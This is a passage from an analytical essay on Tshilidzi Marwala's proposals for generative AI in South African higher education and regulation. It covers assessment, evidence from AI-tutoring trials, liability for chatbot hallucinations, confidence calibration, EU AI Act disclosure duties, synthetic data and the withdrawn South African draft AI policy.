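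A record of prompts has the same weakness, because a chatbot can invent a plausible one too. Business Day's *ChatGPT prompts a big review of teaching at SA's tertiary institutions* (2023) reported that asking students to show how they had used ChatGPT was already under discussion.

### Should students go back to the exam hall?

Andy Carolin, an associate professor at the University of Johannesburg, responded to a similar argument in May 2025, a year before Marwala made his. In the Daily Maverick article *ChatGPT poses an existential threat to universities and the integrity of degrees*, the first reply Carolin lists from colleagues is "Let's rethink what we are assessing". He agrees that the question is important, but he writes that setting tasks that call for creativity or communication doesn't always help, because ChatGPT is so good at imitating insightful text.

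Carolin fears that universities are awarding degrees to students who have barely attempted the work. When he told a group of undergraduates that they could not use ChatGPT for an assessment, one asked, "But where are we supposed to get our ideas?" Like Marwala, he supports compulsory AI modules, but not as a replacement for subject knowledge. He sees little alternative in many disciplines to in-person discussions, tests and exams.

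He has no figures for how many students cheat their way through a degree. Surveys of AI use don't supply them either, because they count ordinary study as well as cheating. Brainstorm's *Teaching and learning* (2025) cites a Digital Education Council survey in which 86% of students used generative AI in their studies. In that survey, 69% used it to search for information, but only 24% used it to create a first draft.

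Ten days later, Daily Maverick published a reply, *AI prompts us to rethink the very foundations of higher education systems*. It compares AI to the calculator, which made some memorised knowledge less important, and proposes two kinds of assessment. "Unaided" tests, probably taken in person, would check what students can do alone. "Aided" tests would require them to use AI, disclose it and have their prompts examined. The reply also predicts that AI will take over much of the teaching, marking and administration, with fewer lecturers and much cheaper degrees.

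So the two sides disagree less about exams than their headlines suggest. They differ mainly over how much students need to know without AI's help, and Carolin has the better case on this. A student who has learned little economics will not notice a bad argument about the minimum wage, even after a good course on AI literacy. Universities therefore need some tests without AI, even if their only aim is to produce graduates who can use it well.

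Marwala's views on personalised teaching and micro-credentials are closer to those in the reply, though he doesn't go as far as predicting universities with hardly any staff.

South African universities have become more specific about assessment than he is. Mashabane (2026) reports in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* that the University of Cape Town switched off its AI detector in October 2025, Stellenbosch University stopped using one at the end of that year, and the University of the Free State announced that it would stop from July 2026. They are turning to supervised tests, oral presentations and assessments that follow a student's work over time. The University of Johannesburg combines redesigned assessments with detectors and requires staff to review the detectors' results.

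North-West University still finds detectors useful as a first indication and quotes a false positive rate below 1%. If 50,000 students each hand in ten honest essays a year, software with a 1% rate will wrongly flag 5,000 essays. Lecturers who follow up a flag by questioning the student are giving an oral exam anyway.

Manamela also gave a fuller list than Marwala in October 2026. He wants assessments to show whether students can ask a question worth answering, weigh evidence, reason about ethics, collaborate and apply their knowledge to an unfamiliar problem, according to SAnews' *Universities urged to rethink learning in age of AI* (2026). A lecturer could test the last of these in an exam by giving students a case they have never seen.

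### Does AI help students learn?

Marwala's 2024 lectures assume that AI tutoring improves learning. The experiments suggest that it depends heavily on how the tutor works.

Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised maths with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutor version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. A control group had only their books and notes. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Compared with the control group, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower and those who had used the tutor did about as well.

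The practice scores were therefore a very misleading measure of learning, for the same reason that the take-home essay is. The tutor's hints removed most of the harm, but even the students who received them showed no measurable gain in the exam.

A trial at Harvard was more encouraging. For *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues had 194 physics students study one topic with an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around discussion and problem-solving. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and typically in less time. The researchers had put worked solutions in the tutor's instructions to keep it from making mistakes. But the trial covered only two lessons and tested students right after each one, so it can't show how much they would remember by the end of term.

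Both trials used models from 2023, and newer ones make fewer mistakes in maths and physics. But pupils can still get the answer without working it out, which was the obstacle to learning in Turkey. Marwala's hopes for personalised teaching are reasonable if universities build or buy tutors that make students do the work, but giving everyone a chatbot is much riskier.

### Who pays for the better model?

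In early 2024 the basic version of ChatGPT was free, while the stronger GPT-4 cost $20 a month, according to *Artificial Intelligence Transforming Higher Education Vol. 2*. At that price, a year's subscription for each of Johannesburg's 50,000 students would cost $12 million. By late 2025, GPT-5 Pro cost R4,000 a month, more than most students could afford.

This is a particular problem for aided assessments, because if students bring their own AI, their marks depend partly on what they can afford. A university could avoid that by giving everyone the same model for the test. Unaided exams avoid the problem during the test, though richer students may still have had a better tutor beforehand.

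Marwala knows how little many students can spend. He told the South African university leaders that national student debt had reached R17 billion, and at Warwick he listed unequal access to digital resources among the main obstacles. In *The Future of AI Is Everyone's Responsibility*, published in October 2026, he adds that an internet connection isn't enough if a country still depends on foreign computing and proprietary models.

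He has also sounded less sure that AI is the answer for the poorest students. In 2024 he argued that universities could use it to reach people in remote areas. In 2026, when the United Nations podcast's host asked how AI could help someone in a village with little access to education, he said he had his "own skepticism" and recommended databases, "even just Wikipedia".

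## What rules and safeguards does he ask for?

Since 2023 Marwala has made proposals about generative AI in articles, lectures, interviews and a policy brief. In most of these proposals he asks people to behave well, but lawmakers could turn some into binding duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already imposes some of these duties.

| Who must act | What he asks for | When | Could a law require it? |
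|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Label artificial training data and publish measures of its quality | September 2023 | Yes, and EU law requires some disclosure |
| Developers | Be open about their models' limits | July 2024 | Yes, and EU law requires it towards companies that build on a model |
| Developers | Have models signal how certain they are | August 2025 | Yes, if the law names a test |
| Users | Doubt answers and verify them | October 2025 to August 2026 | Mainly for people with a professional duty |
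| Lawmakers | Learn enough about AI to question companies | July 2026 | Hardly |
| Governments | Avoid falling behind | November and December 2023 | No |
| Governments | Consider energy, water and land when regulating AI infrastructure | July 2026 | Yes, and EU law covers energy in part |

### Who pays when a chatbot invents a court case?

In his October 2025 article for the United Nations University, Marwala wrote that generative AI has an "accountability gap". When a chatbot invents a claim, he asked, is the developer responsible, or the company that deployed it, or the user who trusted it? Each can blame another, because the developer warned users to check, the deploying company didn't build the model, and the user saw a confident answer from a well-known product. In *How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable*, a 2025 article from MIT Sloan Management Review, he added that companies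 often provide AI "as is", with no guarantees of accuracy, safety or reliability.

Courts have had to answer his question about invented legal citations. In a New York injury claim against the airline Avianca, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing decisions that did not exist. He had asked ChatGPT whether one was real, and the reply was yes. In June 2023 the judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. OpenAI was not a party to the case. In January 2025 a South African high court could trace only two of the nine cases cited in an application for leave to appeal. It referred the matter to the legal profession's regulator and made the law firm pay some of the costs.

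Those rulings follow an ordinary rule, explained in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Unlimited Liability*, that lawyers are responsible for what they file, however they produced it. *The danger of AI hallucinations*, an opinion piece from the University of Fort Hare, goes further and places the duty of care "squarely with us, the end users". That is fair to lawyers, who are paid to know the law, but harsh on a member of the public who asks a chatbot about a tenancy dispute.

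Companies that deploy chatbots have also lost legal cases. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) mention in *Beyond Accuracy* that Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after flying. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling doesn't establish whether the chatbot used a language model.

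Developers are harder to hold liable. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim.

So the gap is narrower than Marwala suggests, because courts can usually find someone responsible where a professional or business owed a duty to the person harmed. The gap is widest for people who take advice from a developer's own chatbot, with no lawyer or airline in between. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, will help some of them. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for injury or damaged property, but not for damaged reputation or purely financial loss.

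Marwala doesn't say who should pay. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) propose spreading accountability along the whole supply chain, including end users. That could recreate the gap unless the law also specifies whom an injured person can sue first.

### Can a model say how sure it is?

Marwala's most useful technical request is that models show how certain their answers are. In his August 2025 United Nations University article, he called for "confidence intervals", which is not quite the right term. A confidence interval is a range around an estimated number, such as a population of 60 to 64 million. For a claim that is either true or false, the user needs a probability.

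That probability should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Of 100 answers given an 80% probability, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Calibration alone is not enough, however. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. If it marks every answer 80% sure, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user cannot tell which answers to check. Checking 300 at random would find about 60 of the 200 errors. Now suppose it marks 700 answers 95% sure and 300 answers 45% sure, and is calibrated on both groups. The second group contains 165 of the errors, so a user who checks those 300 answers would find most of the errors.

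Published tests suggest that models have some of this ability but often overstate their confidence. In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI found that after prediction training, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its results, but they matched much less well after the further training that turned it into a chatbot. In 2024, OpenAI researchers asked several models to state their confidence on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. The models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, and larger models were better calibrated, but they consistently overstated their confidence.

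The results were worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that experts released in 2025. The first models tested got few answers right, and their calibration errors exceeded 70 percentage points. Newer models get far more right, which leaves less room for overconfidence but doesn't show that they can identify their remaining mistakes.

Marwala's request is therefore realistic, but much would depend on how the rule was worded. If a law required only a confidence score, a developer could comply by printing "80%" beside every answer. A regulator could enforce a rule requiring developers to publish calibration results on questions they hadn't seen, along with how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

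### What should developers disclose?

Marwala's most detailed proposals concern synthetic data, which an algorithm generates to resemble real data. *Algorithm Bias* (Marwala, July 2023) calls it a last resort for training AI. *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, September 2023) is more favourable. It describes synthetic data as a way to fill gaps in data from poorer countries, but still advises developers to prefer real data where possible.

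The brief gives an invented example in which a model trained on data from 20 men and 12 women is 97% accurate for men and 65% accurate for women. Adding synthetic records for eight more women raises accuracy for women to 85%. That is optimistic if the generator learned only from the same 12 women, because it can't supply facts about women unlike them. Marwala and his co-authors themselves warn that a narrow dataset produces narrow synthetic data.

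They also point out that everything a language model writes is synthetic data, and that this text is less accurate in Tshivenda (Venda) than in English. As it spreads online, developers will collect it to train new models, which could make those models worse. The brief therefore asks developers to disclose or watermark synthetic data, record where it came from and publish measures of its quality. It also calls for global standards. A follow-up, *Recommendations on the Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models* (de Wilde, Arora and colleagues, including Marwala, 2024), addressed any system that uses some synthetic data.

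The EU has since made part of this compulsory. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- explain a model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content, for which the official template has a section on synthetic data.

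Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models that pose this risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from attackers and report serious incidents. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

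None of these duties requires a general-purpose model to meet a minimum level of factual accuracy or to indicate its confidence. The disclosure of limits is also aimed at businesses. In the July 2024 United Nations University essay, Marwala asked developers to be transparent about their models' limitations, which would benefit everyone.

His advice to users depends on that wider disclosure. In August 2026, in United Nations University's *The "Doubt and Cross-Validate" Protocol*, he compared AI to an exceptionally capable junior analyst who needs supervision when the stakes are high. He says users should ask who owns the training data, what the algorithm optimises, who controls the computers and how someone affected by a decision can appeal. Few people could answer the first three questions about ChatGPT, but a hospital buying an AI system could insist on answers in the contract. His argument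 that checks are part of the system, not an optional extra, therefore suits institutions much better than individuals.

Marwala also worries about what he calls "governance arbitrage". He told the United Nations podcast that companies that dislike a rule in one country will move to another. The EU's AI Act still applies to a developer that moves away if it offers its model in the EU. South Africa's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a company could more easily threaten to leave.

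### The accuracy paradox

Li and his co-authors object to making accuracy the main goal of regulation. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which a more accurate chatbot may do more harm if people stop questioning it. They write that European data protection authorities often make accuracy the main goal. The Swedish authority's remedies, which are much like Marwala's, include retrieval-augmented generation, confidence thresholds and human review.

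In an invented example of how this could happen, a chatbot gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its wary users check 60% of them, so 40 errors get through. A better model makes only 50 errors, but users check just 10% of its answers, so 45 errors get through. The paradox has a limit, though. If the model makes only 20 errors, no more than 20 can get through, even if nobody checks.

Li and colleagues are more convincing about harms that a fact-check wouldn't catch. A chatbot could discuss the minimum wage by citing only studies that found job losses, and every sentence might be correct, yet the reader would think economists agree. Flattery and oversimplification can also mislead without a false statement. Two of Marwala's remedies, confidence scores and verified databases, do little about any of these harms.

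But the three scholars classify all of them as kinds of hallucination, along with a "subservient tone". That definition is so broad that a rule against hallucination would be very hard to apply. A regulator can check whether a cited court case exists, but would have to use judgment to decide when a summary has become too simple. The better conclusion is that accuracy rules should be combined with other safeguards. Marwala would probably accept this, since he insists that accuracy is not truth. Li and his co-authors don't want developers to stop improving accuracy, and they too favour models that express uncertainty.

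### What do lawmakers need to know?

At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance (6–7 July 2026), Marwala told the international affairs news site Geneva Solutions that "you can't regulate what you don't fully understand". Taken literally, this would rule out regulating large language models, because even their developers don't fully understand them. Parliaments regulate medicines without understanding all the chemistry, by requiring trials and employing experts to judge them.

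In the same interview, Marwala said that policymakers needn't become engineers but must be able "to recognise when a company's claims don't hold up". The United Nations University reproduced this passage. If a company told a committee that its chatbot was 95% accurate, for instance, a well-informed member would ask which questions it had answered, how often it had declined to answer and whether it did worse in some languages.

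He also wants lawmakers to turn values such as transparency and fairness into enforceable laws. His own statements are often too general to enforce. In United Nations University's *The Path to Sustainable Development with AI* (2025), for example, he said governance should begin with the values of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A regulator can't test a chatbot against those values, but it could enforce a duty to publish error rates in each of a country's official languages.

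According to the United Nations University's summary, he said in the same July interview that rules for AI infrastructure must take account of energy, water and land. On the podcast he said companies neglect energy efficiency because AI is so profitable that they can afford the waste. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy use, but not its water or land use. Governments could consider all three when deciding whether to permit a data centre. Marwala proposes no limits in either interview.

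### South Africa's missing policy

Marwala had already warned against delay in November 2023, writing in *The Perils of Acting Too Slowly in Embracing Artificial Intelligence* that "lagging is not an option" (Marwala, 2023). He listed eight recommendations that a presidential commission had made in 2020, including one to educate lawmakers on AI. To illustrate the brain drain, he reported that of the 84 doctoral and master's students whose AI theses he had supervised at two Johannesburg universities, 48 had left the country.

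He repeated the warning in a lecture on 6 December. The full text, *The perils and welfare effects of AI* (2023), published by the Johannesburg research institute MISTRA, opens by calling South Africa "woefully static", a phrase missing from the article version, *Resistance Is Futile*. In the article, Marwala described the choice as an engineer would, as maximising AI's promise while minimising its peril. Once AI's promise can't be increased without also increasing its peril, people have to judge how much each matters. He didn't say how much weight he would give each, so the lecture offers little help in choosing between a quick rule and a careful one.

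South Africa is unlikely to have many large models of its own to regulate. Marwala's article put the speed of Lengau, the national supercomputer, at 1.5 quadrillion calculations a second. At that rate, it would take about 211 years to reach the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. The country's rules will therefore mostly concern imported models and the local organisations that use them.

The government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026. Sixteen days later Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). There were at least six, according to McCrindle's *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight*. Most likely, someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.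 The title of Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026) is a later quote from Malatsi.

Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that officials could rework the policy (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). As of late October, the new draft was due before cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that (van Rooyen, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, 2026). The episode supports both of Marwala's warnings, since failing to check the references, which would have taken perhaps a day, delayed the government by most of a year.

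MPs who wanted to scrutinise the new draft needed a briefing as well as knowledge of AI. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in November the officials writing the draft told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief its members, and that the MPs began to consider a dedicated AI act. Even a finished policy would not by itself create enforceable duties. Until Parliament passes a law, South African courts will have to handle chatbot errors with general rules, such as the professional duties they have already applied to lawyers.
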